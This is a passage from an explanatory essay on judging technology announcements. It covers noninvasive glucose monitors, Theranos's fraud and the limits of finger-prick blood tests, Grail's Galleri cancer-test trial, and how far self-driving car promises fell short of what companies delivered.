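Publicity helps these companies survive. Smith says that almost all premature glucose announcements were meant to attract attention to a company that was raising money, whereas a software company that bluffs about a launch date may want to keep a rival out of the market. News outlets keep reporting the end of finger pricks, and hundreds of thousands of newly diagnosed people each year haven't heard it before, so a start-up may benefit from an announcement even if it never has a product to sell. The most useful thing for a forecaster to find out is what has changed since the last attempt with the same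 method.

### The most promising devices

Lepu's ring has progressed further than any of Smith's cases. By June 2026, China's regulator had approved it in the country's strictest category of medical device. It was the first noninvasive monitor approved there for continuous readings, which it takes every five minutes. The company reports a MARD of 9.2% from its clinical trial, which would make it as accurate as many sensors that sit under the skin. A Lepu manager said the usual figures are under 10% for those sensors and about 5% for finger-prick meters.

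The ring uses near-infrared light, the method with the most failures. Lepu says it solved the problem of varying skin and surroundings by calibrating the ring to each wearer and training its software on three years of clinical data. According to the Beijing News (新京报) report *测血糖告别扎针，北京企业自主研发无创血糖仪获批上市* (2026), a new user has to prick a finger once before eating and once two hours after a meal, then recalibrate every month. Yet 中金在线's *戴上指环即可监测血糖变化，乐普GluRing无创血糖仪新品京东健康全网首发* (2026), which reads like publicity for the launch on 6 August, describes a product that needs no needles, blood or test strips.

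The ring gets "in weaker form" in the table because of that difference. A more lenient scorer could give it "as stated", because a few finger pricks a month are a large improvement on several a day. The accuracy figure is harder to judge. Calibration gives the software the wearer's usual glucose levels before and after a meal, and a device can score well for a while by staying close to those values. An independent test of whether the ring detects glucose would have to be done weeks after calibration, at unusual times and at dangerously low glucose levels. Lepu's own manager said that home readings are usually less accurate than those taken by hospital staff.

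Raman sensing has also advanced. In December 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a shoebox-sized device that had tracked glucose about as well as two commercial sensors under the skin. They tested it for four hours on one healthy volunteer, who had two sugary drinks during that time. A Raman signal is more specific to glucose than a near-infrared one, so the match is less likely to be an accident. But a sugary drink produces the smooth curve that Smith warns about, and a test on one healthy person can't show how the device would perform in people with diabetes.

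TechSpot's *This smart ring can measure your blood sugar using sweat* (2026) reported in July that a prototype ring from the University of California measures glucose in sweat. As with Google's lens, it is unclear whether the glucose it measures follows blood glucose closely enough. No earlier attempt with sweat had led to a successful product by the time of Smith's book.

### Selling a glucose wearable without review

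In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which glucose monitors companies may sell for managing diabetes. In *Do Not Use Smartwatches or Smart Rings to Measure Blood Glucose Levels* (2024), the FDA warned that it had not authorized any watch or ring that measured glucose on its own, although dozens of companies were making them. The warning did not cover watches that only display readings from a sensor under the skin. A wrong reading can lead someone to take too much insulin, which can cause a coma or death within hours.

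As of early December 2026, the FDA appears not to have authorized any noninvasive monitor for managing diabetes. Meanwhile, sensors that pierce the skin have kept improving. In June the FDA (2026) cleared the first continuous monitor that children can use without a prescription, and in August the FDA (2026) authorized one that measures both glucose and ketones, acids that can build up dangerously in people with diabetes. A noninvasive product that arrives ten years late has to compete with these newer sensors, not the ones on sale when the company announced it.

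Under FDA's January 2026 guidance on low-risk wellness products, *General Wellness* (2026), a company can now sell without FDA review a noninvasive wearable that displays glucose estimates, provided that the wearable is only for wellness. The company can't present it as a way to diagnose or manage a disease or as a substitute for an authorized monitor, and the wearable can't tell users to take medical action.

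If the numbers look like those that doctors use, the company must have evidence that they are accurate, but its own testing can be enough. The FDA states that being covered by the guidance does not show that a product is safe or effective. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), a wearable can, for example, estimate glucose to show how food affects the user if the company specifically warns people with diabetes against using it. Such a wearable would not be suitable for people with diabetes, who have waited longest for a noninvasive monitor.

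This makes it easier for a company to claim that it has delivered. Suppose a start-up promises a needle-free monitor for people with diabetes by 2028, and by that date releases a wellness watch that people with diabetes are told not to use. Its grade should be "in weaker form". If the start-up had promised only a watch that displays glucose estimates, the same product would earn "as stated". Before the product goes on sale, a scorer therefore has to record who it was meant for and what they were supposed to do with the readings.

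## Theranos and blood testing from small samples

A finger prick gives enough blood to measure glucose. Theranos, a Californian start-up that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, announced that it could run a wide range of laboratory tests on a similar amount. In September 2013 it began offering them in Walgreens pharmacies, first in Palo Alto and later mostly in Arizona. According to *Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults* (Kidd, Hoffman and colleagues), Theranos typically collected no more than 150 microlitres of blood, about a tenth of what a conventional laboratory draws from a vein, and charged about a fifth of the conventional price. Fortune (2016) put the company's value at $9 billion.

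### What Theranos's own device could do

In March 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American investment law, charged Theranos, Holmes and the company's former president, Ramesh Balwani, with fraud. SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018) alleges that they raised more than $700 million by leading investors to believe that a portable analyzer could run comprehensive tests on drops of blood from a finger. The analyzer could complete only a few tests, and Theranos ran most patients' tests on other manufacturers' machines. The table gives the SEC complaint's figures for the difference between what Theranos claimed and what it could do, and the last row adds the one test that the FDA cleared.

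| Tests | Number |
|---|---|
| On the menu Theranos published for patients | More than 200 |
| Run for patients on Theranos's own analyzer | About 12 |
| Run on other manufacturers' machines, some of them modified to accept finger-prick samples | The rest |
| Cleared by the FDA for Theranos's own system | 1, for a herpes virus, in July 2015 |

The SEC also alleged that Theranos had told investors it would take in more than $100 million in 2014, when its revenue was little more than $100,000. The company had also said that the US military was using its products in Afghanistan, which was untrue.

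Theranos and Holmes settled without admitting or denying the charges, so the settlement didn't establish that they had committed fraud. The criminal trials are stronger evidence. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes on four counts of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the counts about patients. That July another jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts, including those about patients. The judge in both cases sentenced Holmes to more than 11 years in prison and Balwani to almost 13.

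Laboratory inspectors had found serious problems years earlier. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that regulates clinical laboratories, finished inspecting Theranos's laboratory in Newark, California, on 23 December 2015. In January 2016 CMS sent the company a list of deficiencies and said that those in hematology, which includes blood counts, put patients' health in immediate jeopardy. Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'* cites a CMS report in which only 95 of more than 17,000 laboratories had any hematology deficiency. Theranos said in a statement, quoted in KQED's *Government says Theranos lab problems pose immediate jeopardy to patients*, that the finding did not apply to the whole laboratory.

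In a letter of 18 March quoted by Dark Daily (2016), CMS rejected Theranos's evidence that it had fixed the problems. Theranos then withdrew two years of results from its Edison device, according to FDAnews' *CMS Imposes Sanctions on Theranos; Bans CEO from Lab for Two Years*. It sent corrected results to doctors and patients and voided some results. In July 2016 CMS imposed sanctions, including a two-year ban on Holmes running a laboratory. The company closed in 2018.

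Some employees knew that the Edison was unreliable. *Startup Ethics*, a study of scientists and engineers at Theranos, describes how Erika Cheung, a lab associate, checked the machine before a patient's vitamin D test by running a sample with a known amount of vitamin D. A reading more than two standard deviations from the known value counted as a failure, and the machine failed twice. If its errors followed a bell curve, a properly working machine would fail about one check in 20, and two in a row about once in 400. A colleague from the research laboratory deleted two data points as outliers, tested the patient's sample and sent out the result. Cheung testified at Holmes's trial that this happened often and that Theranos had no definition of an outlier. Without one, staff could make almost any failed check pass by deleting the readings that caused the failure.

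The claim that the analyzer could run the full menu gets the grade "never delivered", and the pharmacy service gets "withdrawn after launch".

### Why a drop of blood is hard to test

Blood from a finger prick comes from tiny vessels called capillaries and passes over cut skin. *Improving Anemia Assessment in Clinical and Public Health Settings* warns that fluid from the surrounding tissue can mix with the blood and distort the result, so staff should wipe away the first drop and avoid squeezing the finger. For example, a man might have 14 grams of hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, in each decilitre of blood. If tissue fluid made up a tenth of the drop, he would appear to have 12.6 grams, which is below the usual threshold of 13 for diagnosing anemia in men.

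Successive drops from the same finger also differ. Bond and Richards-Kortum (2015), in *Drop-to-drop variation in the cellular components of fingerprick blood*, measured six drops in a row from each of 11 people on a hospital-grade analyzer. For hemoglobin, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) was up to 3.4 times higher in the drops than in samples from a vein. It was up to 4 times higher for platelets, which help blood clot, up to 5.7 times for white cells and up to 7.7 times for granulocytes, a type of white cell. In ten smaller drops from each of seven other people, measured on a portable device, hemoglobin varied up to 5 times more than in blood from a vein.

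TMC's *Blood test results vary from drop to drop in fingerprick tests* (2015) reports that in some people, hemoglobin changed by more than 2 g/dL from one drop to the next, which could make a healthy person look anemic. The researchers followed good practice, wiping away the first drop and not squeezing the finger, so careless collection doesn't explain the variation.

Eighteen people are too few to show how common such large swings are, but a later study, *Drops of Capillary Blood Are Not Appropriate for Hemoglobin Measurement*, supports the main finding. Hemoglobin measurements from two consecutive drops generally agreed to within about 1.2 g/dL, compared with 0.5 g/dL for pairs of measurements from a vein and 0.6 g/dL for pairs from several drops mixed together.

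Mixing drops reduces variation because their random differences partly cancel out. If the drops vary independently, averaging *n* of them divides the standard deviation by the square root of *n*, so the average of nine drops varies a third as much as a single drop. Bond and Richards-Kortum needed six to nine drops for consistent results, and found that 60 to 100 microlitres of blood brought the variation down to that of the instrument.

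Theranos's samples of up to 150 microlitres could therefore have been large enough for a reliable blood count. The difficulty was running many other tests on the same sample, because thirty tests would get only 5 microlitres each, a fraction of a drop. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2015 that Theranos diluted finger-prick samples to make enough liquid for ordinary machines. Dilution magnifies errors because the laboratory has to multiply the reading to correct for it. If a machine is accurate to within 0.1 units and the sample has been diluted tenfold, the result is accurate only to within 1 unit.

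Small samples are even worse for rare substances. If a millilitre of blood contains 20 copies of a virus, a 50-microlitre drop contains one copy on average. About 37% of such drops contain none, so even a perfect machine would miss the virus in them.

### Small-sample tests that succeeded

Companies have brought finger-prick tests to market by limiting what they measure. Glucose meters, for example, measure one abundant substance. *Point-of-care method for total white cell count* evaluated a HemoCue device that counts white cells. The device's finger-prick and vein results were within 5% of each other in all eight volunteers.

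The HemoScreen, which the FDA cleared in 2018, produces a complete blood count from a drop of blood. In *Home self-testing of complete blood counts in patients with breast cancer*, patients having chemotherapy used it on themselves. Their results matched laboratory results slightly less well than results from vein blood did, and the device tended to undercount platelets. In December 2023 the FDA cleared the MiniDraw, from the medical supplier Becton Dickinson, for cholesterol panels, some chemistry tests and hemoglobin. The MiniDraw collects blood from a finger for conventional laboratory machines, so the company didn't have to invent a new analyzer.

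These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Bond and Richards-Kortum. Readings within 5% for eight volunteers are evidence that one device can work on a small sample, but they don't show how often it would fail in a large clinic. *Comparison of Venous and Capillary Differential Leukocyte Counts*, an earlier study of 36 pairs of samples, is weaker evidence. It reports a squared correlation of 0.98 between white-cell counts from a finger and from a vein, but that figure combined total counts with counts of three cell types. Totals are many times larger than counts of the rarest type, so the correlation would be high even if individual readings were some way off.

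Several finger-prick tests already worked in 2013, but none came anywhere near running 200 tests on a single new device. A forecaster who used them as the reference class anyway would have thought Theranos was likely to succeed.

### What an outside test found

Kidd and colleagues tested Theranos's service in July 2015 on 60 healthy adults in Phoenix, Arizona. Each volunteer gave blood four times, over about three hours on average. The first and last samples came from a vein, and the researchers divided them between Quest and LabCorp, the two largest American testing companies. In between, the volunteer had finger pricks at two Theranos locations. The labs made the same 22 measurements on each sample, including cholesterol and blood counts. Taking the vein samples before and after the finger pricks made it less likely that changes in a volunteer's blood over the day would explain a difference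 between Theranos's results and the other companies' results.

| | Theranos | LabCorp | Quest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible measurements | 2,640 | 7,920 | 7,920 |
| Results missing | 2.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Results outside the normal range | 12.2% | 8.3% | 7.5% |

At these rates, a healthy person who had all 22 measurements would average 2.7 abnormal results from Theranos and about 1.7 from either of the others. The extra result could lead to an unnecessary repeat test or a visit to a doctor. The difference was largest for lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, which Theranos reported as abnormal 4.5 times as often as the others did.

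Some of the gap could come from differences in the companies' normal ranges. Kidd and colleagues also compared the measurements themselves, adjusting for age, sex, collection time and differences between volunteers, and found that 15 of the 22 differed significantly among the three services. Theranos's cholesterol results were not equivalent to the others'. Because all the volunteers were healthy, the study couldn't measure how often each service would miss a disease.

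Yet Kidd and colleagues concluded that Theranos's results mostly agreed with the other laboratories', except for cholesterol. The researchers deliberately treated each service as a black box, as a doctor ordering a test would, so they did not know which machine had produced a result. If Theranos ran a sample on a commercial analyzer, good agreement was little evidence that its own device worked. The study independently checked the service but not the capability that investors were paying for. To test that capability, someone would have had to watch Theranos's device process the samples.

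### Why the warnings didn't spread

The volunteers' samples took five days to collect, but Kidd and colleagues published their results in March 2016, two and a half years after the first Walgreens launch. They found no earlier independent, rigorous and public evaluation of the finger-prick system. Theranos was a private company and kept its methods secret.

In February 2015, John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the reliability of medical research, had criticised Theranos in the journal JAMA for "stealth research", his term for announcing medical advances in the press without publishing the evidence in journals where other scientists can examine it. He objected to the missing evidence but had not shown that the tests were inaccurate. An investor could reply that Theranos was protecting trade secrets, as many honest companies do.

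Cristea, Cahan and Ioannidis reported in 2019 that most health start-ups valued at $1 billion or more had published few peer-reviewed papers, and that two of them, 23andMe and Adaptive Biotechnologies, had produced a large share of the total. Secrecy on its own is a weak sign of fraud, since it was normal among successful start-ups too, but it still leaves a forecaster with less reason to believe a company's claims.

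American regulation also let Theranos sell most of its tests without proving to the FDA that they worked. The FDA reviews test kits and machines sold to laboratories, but for decades it generally chose not to review laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and runs itself. Theranos could treat its tests as laboratory-developed because it processed the blood collected at Walgreens in its own laboratories. CMS supervised those laboratories, but its inspectors check how a laboratory operates and don't approve new tests before they go on sale. According to Fortune, the Newark laboratory was inspected in December 2013, a few months after the launch, and not again until 2015.

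In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule to phase out most of this exemption over four years. It argued that the exemption dated from a time when most laboratory tests were simple and local, but laboratories now sold complex tests nationwide. Laboratories objected that the cost of review would force them to drop useful tests, especially for rare diseases. A federal judge in Texas struck down the rule in March 2025, holding that these tests are services, not medical devices, and the FDA removed it from its regulations that September. Laboratories can still sell such tests without FDA approval.

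FDA review would probably have kept many of Theranos's tests off the market. But a company can win clearance for one test and still give investors the impression that it has a device that can run 200. The FDA also doesn't check what a company tells investors about its revenue or military customers.

### A cancer test sold before its main trial

Grail, another Californian company, sells its Galleri test without FDA approval. The test checks DNA fragments in the blood for signs of more than 50 cancers. It uses an ordinary sample from a vein, so it avoids the problems of finger-prick blood. Grail began selling it in the United States in June 2021. Buyers typically pay $700 or more, according to ABC News' *FDA panel endorses first-of-a-kind cancer blood test from Grail* (2026).

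The largest test of whether Galleri helps patients is a trial in England's National Health Service (NHS). Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*, reported the main result in September, more than five years after Galleri went on sale. The trial enrolled 142,250 people aged 50 to 77 and invited them to give blood once a year for three years. Laboratory staff tested samples from a randomly chosen half of them and stored the rest. The researchers then counted how many people in each group were diagnosed with cancer at stage III or IV, the two most advanced stages. They looked first at 12 types that cause most cancer deaths.

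They chose this measure because finding more early cancers doesn't prove that a test helps. Some early cancers would never have caused harm, and detecting them exposes people to needless treatment. If a test finds dangerous cancers sooner, fewer should be found late.

Galleri did not reduce late-stage cancers in the trial. The rate was 300.5 per 100,000 person-years in the tested group and 292.5 in the other, a ratio of 1.03. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.92 to 1.14. Before the trial, the researchers had projected a ratio of about 0.80, a 20% reduction. The interval rules out a reduction that large over the period they studied, but not one of a few percent.

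The tested group had fewer stage IV cancers of the 12 types than the other group (341 against 394) but more stage III cancers (360 against 287). Charles Swanton, one of the trial's leaders, argued in a statement from NHS-Galleri that the reduction in stage IV cases matters to patients because stage III cancers are often easier to treat. That reduction grew each year, from 9% in the first round of testing to 22% in the second and 26% in the third. A first round of screening finds cancers that have been growing for years, so later rounds may give a better idea of what regular testing would do.

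This is a reasonable case for continuing the trial, but it is weaker evidence than the main result. The researchers' plan did not allow a formal test of the stage IV figures once the main measure had failed. Over all three rounds the reduction was 14%, with an uncertainty interval that extended to zero. Finding a cancer at stage III instead of stage IV also may not prolong a patient's life. The researchers plan to analyse cancer deaths three and six years after the final visits, but the trial was not designed to be large enough to detect a difference in them.

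Grail funded the trial and shared responsibility for its design and analysis, so the trial was not fully independent. But the cancer diagnoses came from a national registry, and Grail had no motive to invent a disappointing result.

Galleri does detect cancer, but it missed most cases in each round of testing. Of 1,801 positive results in the trial, 937 (52%) led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 35 of 92 (38%) in an earlier study that *The Terminator* describes. False alarms were rare, affecting about one in 200 people without cancer in each round. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* reports that Galleri detected 27% to 37% of all cancers in a given round.

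In September 2026, an FDA advisory panel voted unanimously, with ten members voting, that Galleri was safe, six to four that it was effective, and seven to two, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks, according to Disabled World's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026), which reprints Grail's account. But the panel objected to calling it an "early detection" test, ABC News reports. In an editorial published with the trial, the answer to whether Galleri was ready for screening whole populations was "an unambiguous 'no'" (quoted in Levin-Scherz, *Grail multicancer early detection test*, 2026). The panel was considering whether people should be able to choose the test, which requires less evidence than offering it to everyone. The FDA's own decision was still months away.

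A scorer should therefore grade Grail's claims separately. Its Galleri test is available and can detect some cancers, but Grail hasn't shown that the test reduces late-stage disease. Customers had been paying for it for years before anyone had good evidence on whether it did.

### Whether a fraud belongs in the base rate

Grail tested an uncertain claim and published a result that hurt its case, while Theranos's leaders deceived investors about what their device could already do. That difference is a reason to leave Theranos out of a base rate for honest companies. A forecaster can learn little about how often executives lie from engineers' optimism about a difficult project, and one notorious fraud could make every blood-test start-up look suspect.

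Theranos should stay in the denominator of the delivery rate, because a forecaster in 2013 didn't know it was a fraud. If 60 of 100 announcements lead to products, 36 fail for honest reasons and 4 are fraudulent, the delivery rate is 60%. Leaving out the frauds raises it to 60 in 96, or 62.5%, but that figure is useful only to someone who can identify the frauds in advance. Theranos should count as one announcement, however many times Holmes repeated the claim.

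The reason a company missed a deadline affects how likely it is to deliver later. An honest team that underestimated a problem may solve it with more time or money, but more time is less likely to help a company that has been hiding that its device doesn't work. Honest error and deception can also overlap, because a founder who expects a device to work soon may start describing it as if it already does. Theranos had built a real analyzer and won clearance for one test on it.

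Jina Choi, who ran the SEC's San Francisco office, said when announcing the charges that innovators must tell investors what their technology can do today, not just what they hope it might do. Securities law also treats forecasts more leniently than false statements about the present. Claims about the present are useful to a forecaster because someone can check them immediately. An investor who suspected Theranos only of optimism could have asked to see the analyzer run a full set of tests on finger-prick samples, with another laboratory testing the same people. That demonstration would also have exposed the fraud, as long as Theranos could not move the samples to another machine.

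## Deadlines for self-driving cars

The companies that promised self-driving cars had prototypes that could drive, and they gave reporters and politicians rides in them, whereas Theranos hid a device that could run only a few tests. Google started its project in 2009, and by 2018 several carmakers and the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft had each named a year when such cars would be in service. They missed those dates, most by years. Yet by September 2026 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, was carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel in 14 American cities.

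### What "self-driving" can mean

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, and at Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that American insurers fund, describes the other four in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 3 the driver can stop watching in some conditions but must take over when the car asks. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within set limits, such as a mapped area or good weather. A Level 5 car could drive in all conditions, and nobody has built one.

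"Self-driving" can therefore refer to three different products. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 feature that owners have to watch. Waymo runs Level 4 taxis in areas it has mapped. A car that takes its owner anywhere would be Level 5. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in artificial intelligence since 1976, recalls that people once took "self-driving" to mean a family car that needed no driver, and that it now usually means a taxi service.

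Brooks also doubts that the taxis fully qualify as Level 4, because remote staff advise a car when it gets stuck. The companies don't publish how often this happens, but he says people believe it is every few miles. Waymo replies that its staff give the car information about an unusual scene, and that outside auditors found this consistent with calling the cars autonomous. IIHS classifies them as Level 4. The help makes little difference to a passenger, who still rides without a driver, but it adds to the cost of each trip and can fail when many cars need it at once.

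### The promises and what followed

The table lists 13 announcements by seven companies, with their grades as of early December 2026.

| Company and date | Promise | Outcome | Delivery grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, September 2012 | Co-founder Sergey Brin: ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix suburbs in October 2020 | Late |
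| Nissan, August 2013 | Commercially viable self-driving cars by 2020 | Cars that steer themselves on some motorways while the driver watches the road | In weaker form |
| Google, March 2015 | Project head Chris Urmson: his son, aged 11, won't need a driving licence in four and a half years | Driverless taxis in some cities, starting in 2020 | In weaker form |
| Ford, August 2016 | Level 4 taxis in high volume, without steering wheels or pedals, in 2021 | Argo AI, the developer Ford backed, closed in 2022 | Never delivered |
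| Lyft, September 2016 | Co-founder John Zimmer: most Lyft rides will be in self-driving cars within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 | Never delivered |
| Tesla, October 2016 | Chief executive Elon Musk: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla made no such drive in 2017 | Never delivered |
| General Motors (GM), November 2017 | Driverless taxis at large scale in dense cities in 2019 | GM's subsidiary Cruise opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022; GM suspended it in 2023 and closed it in 2024 | Withdrawn after launch |
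| Uber, January 2018 | Chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi: self-driving cars in real service within 18 months | Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit in 2020, and later offered rides in Waymo's cars | Never delivered |
| Tesla, April 2019 | Musk: more than a million robotaxis in 2020, including cars that customers own | No driverless taxis in 2020, and only a company-run service since | Never delivered |
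| Tesla, January 2021 | Musk: the car will drive itself more reliably than a person within the year | Owners still have to supervise | Never delivered |
| Tesla, October 2024 | Musk: unsupervised driving in Texas and California in 2025, in existing models | Company-run driverless taxis in Texas, for customers from 2026 | In weaker form |
| Tesla, January 2025 | Musk: a paid service in Austin with no supervision in June 2025 | Opened that June with an employee in each car; customers first rode without one in January 2026 | Late |
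| Tesla, October 2025 | Musk: hopes to be in six more cities by the end of 2025 | Driverless rides in three of the six by November 2026 | In weaker form |

None of the 13 announcements is rated "as stated". Six come from Tesla and largely repeat one promise, so counting by company is fairer. Two of the seven companies, Google and Tesla, now have driverless taxis on the road. GM had them but gave up, Nissan sells driver assistance, and the other three stopped developing their own self-driving systems.

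Some of the grades depend on how strictly a scorer reads the words. Urmson was speaking about his family, and a teenager in San Francisco can now get around without a licence more easily than in 2015. Tesla's million robotaxis could count as "in weaker form", since the company has some, but "never delivered" describes the result better because the shortfall is so large and using customers' own cars was central to the plan.

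People remember these promises partly because they failed, so the table can't give a base rate. Brooks's list has less of this problem because he collected its 20 forecasts by industry executives in 2017, before anyone knew how they would turn out. Eighteen named a year up to 2025, and he finds that none of the 18 has come true, on time or late. He was illustrating hype, so he may have picked the boldest forecasts, and someone who counts cars with remote assistance as self-driving might score some of the forecasts as late rather than failed.

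Waymo has a much better record with short-range announcements about individual cities. It promised to open in Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and did. For 2026 it promised Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, and it opened in all five and several others. By then it had a working service and was repeating something it had already done. It did less well on its older promises about scale. In March 2018 Waymo said it would add up to 20,000 Jaguars over the next few years, enough for about a million trips a day. In May 2025, according to Brooks, it had 1,500.

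### How late the cars were

Brin promised delivery within five years, and the slip ratio for his promise (actual time divided by promised time) depends on what counts as delivery.

| What counts as delivery | Date | Years from announcement | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public ride with a safety driver at the wheel | April 2017 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Anyone can hail a driverless car in one group of suburbs | October 2020 | 8.0 | 1.6 |
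| Driverless service in ten cities | Between January and September 2026 | 13.3 to 13.9 | 2.7 to 2.8 |
| A car that drives itself anywhere | Not yet | More than 14.2 | More than 2.8 |

Google was early on the most lenient reading. The second row is closest to what Brin said, because he spoke of ordinary people experiencing the technology and did not promise it everywhere. The ratio in the last row is a minimum and rises by 0.2 each year.

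GM planned to open Cruise's driverless cars to the public in about 2.1 years and took 4.2, a ratio of 2.0. Tesla promised Austin customers rides without an employee in five months and took twelve, a ratio of 2.4. If delivery means a whole Austin fleet without supervisors, Tesla took about 19 months and the ratio is 3.8. Bonk (2026) reported in August, in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, that the whole fleet appeared to be running without supervisors.

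On the narrowest reasonable definitions, the three actual waits were 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4 times as long as announced, while the delays ranged from seven months to three years. For these promises, multiplying the announced wait by about two would have worked better than adding a fixed number of months, the reverse of what Bayus and colleagues found for software. But three cases are very few, and they exclude every company that never opened a driverless service.

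### Why demonstrations misled people

In October 2015 Google sent Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, through Austin alone in a car with no steering wheel. According to IIHS, Waymo did not begin even limited operation there until 2024.

A successful short trip is very weak evidence of safety. American drivers are involved in about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, or one every 1.3 million miles. A car that injured people a thousand times as often, once every 1,300 miles on average, would still finish a ten-mile demonstration without hurting anyone more than 99% of the time. The company can also choose the route and the weather, and repeat the trip until it goes well. Tesla's 2016 video of a car driving itself is an example. Ashok Elluswamy, an engineer on the Autopilot team who later became its director of software, testified in 2022 that the car had followed a route mapped in advance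 and that drivers had taken over during practice runs.

Progress also slows once engineers have fixed the common failures. In an invented example, a car fails ten times in every 10,000 miles. Nine of these failures come from a few common problems, such as misreading lane markings in the rain. The tenth comes from a pool of 1,000 strange situations, each of which arises once in ten million miles. Fixing the common problems cuts the failure rate by 90%, and an executive who sees this may expect to finish in a year or two. But solving any one strange situation then removes only a thousandth of the remaining failures. Google had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by the end of 2015, which would have been enough to meet only about 120 of the 1,000 situations.

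In 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise taxi then dragged the person for tens of feet. Brooks describes a milder case outside his house. A delivery truck had a nine-foot load sticking out from its tailgate, and an empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past while he stood in its way. He thinks a human driver would have understood the scene and turned around.

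A rare event can also affect a whole fleet at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm, a precaution that had worked in ordinary conditions. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Stationary Waymos blocked intersections, and the company suspended its service in the area.

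### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

If a demonstration is too short, a company might hope to prove safety by driving for longer. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American policy research organisation RAND, calculated how far it would have to drive.

Let *F* be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − *F*, and the chance of getting through *n* miles is (1 − *F*)ⁿ, if each mile carries the same independent risk. In 2013 Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so for human drivers *F* is 0.0000000109. To show with 95% confidence that a car does no worse, a company needs a run so long that a car with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a death:

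(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *F*). For a very small *F*, ln(1 − *F*) is almost exactly −*F*, so

*n* ≈ −ln 0.05 ÷ *F* = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year and would need about 12.5 years to drive the required distance if no one is killed. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to about 578 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same formula requires only about 3.9 million miles without an injury. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show before a car's release that its death rate was low enough.

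A participant in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that this calculation ignores everything engineers know about a car before it goes on the road. He argues that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence they already have. Suppose laboratory tests and simulations leave a car equally likely to match the human death rate or to be ten times as deadly. After 25 million miles without a death, the chance that it matches the human rate rises from 50% to 92%. If the alternative is a car only twice as deadly, the same 25 million miles raise that chance to just 57%, so detecting a slightly worse car takes far longer.

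Waymo opened to the public in 2020 without waiting to reach 275 million miles. By then it had reported 65,000 miles in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel, and millions more with a safety driver. It drove the rest of its driverless miles with passengers on board, reaching a total of 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, according to its safety data.

That is almost exactly the figure in the RAND calculation, but it doesn't complete the proof, because the calculation assumes no deaths and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. A simple count includes such crashes regardless of who caused them. The human death rate also covers motorways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison uses only city streets. Waymo says its cars have driven too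 few miles to judge their effect on deaths.

### What Waymo delivered

Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities with Waymo service in September, after openings in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. A blog post by The Last Driver License Holder, *4 Million Trips Per Month* (2026), counts the same service as 13 metropolitan areas. A newly opened city may not be open to everyone, because Waymo often begins with people who have signed up in advance. It did not let everyone hail a ride in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa until 14 October (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Later that month it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

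The most reliable ride figures come from California's regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week. The cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, which costs money and earns nothing.

National totals are less certain. The Last Driver License Holder suggests 4 million trips a month, or about 930,000 a week. California accounts for 55% of the driverless miles Waymo has published, and if it had the same share of rides, a rough national total would be 650,000 a week. New cities elsewhere have probably reduced California's share, so the true figure may lie between the two. Either total would be far above the 250,000 a week that eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives for April 2025, and the 10,000 a week in May 2023. eWeek also noted that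 Waymo could reach a million a week by early 2026 if it kept growing at that rate, but it apparently fell short.

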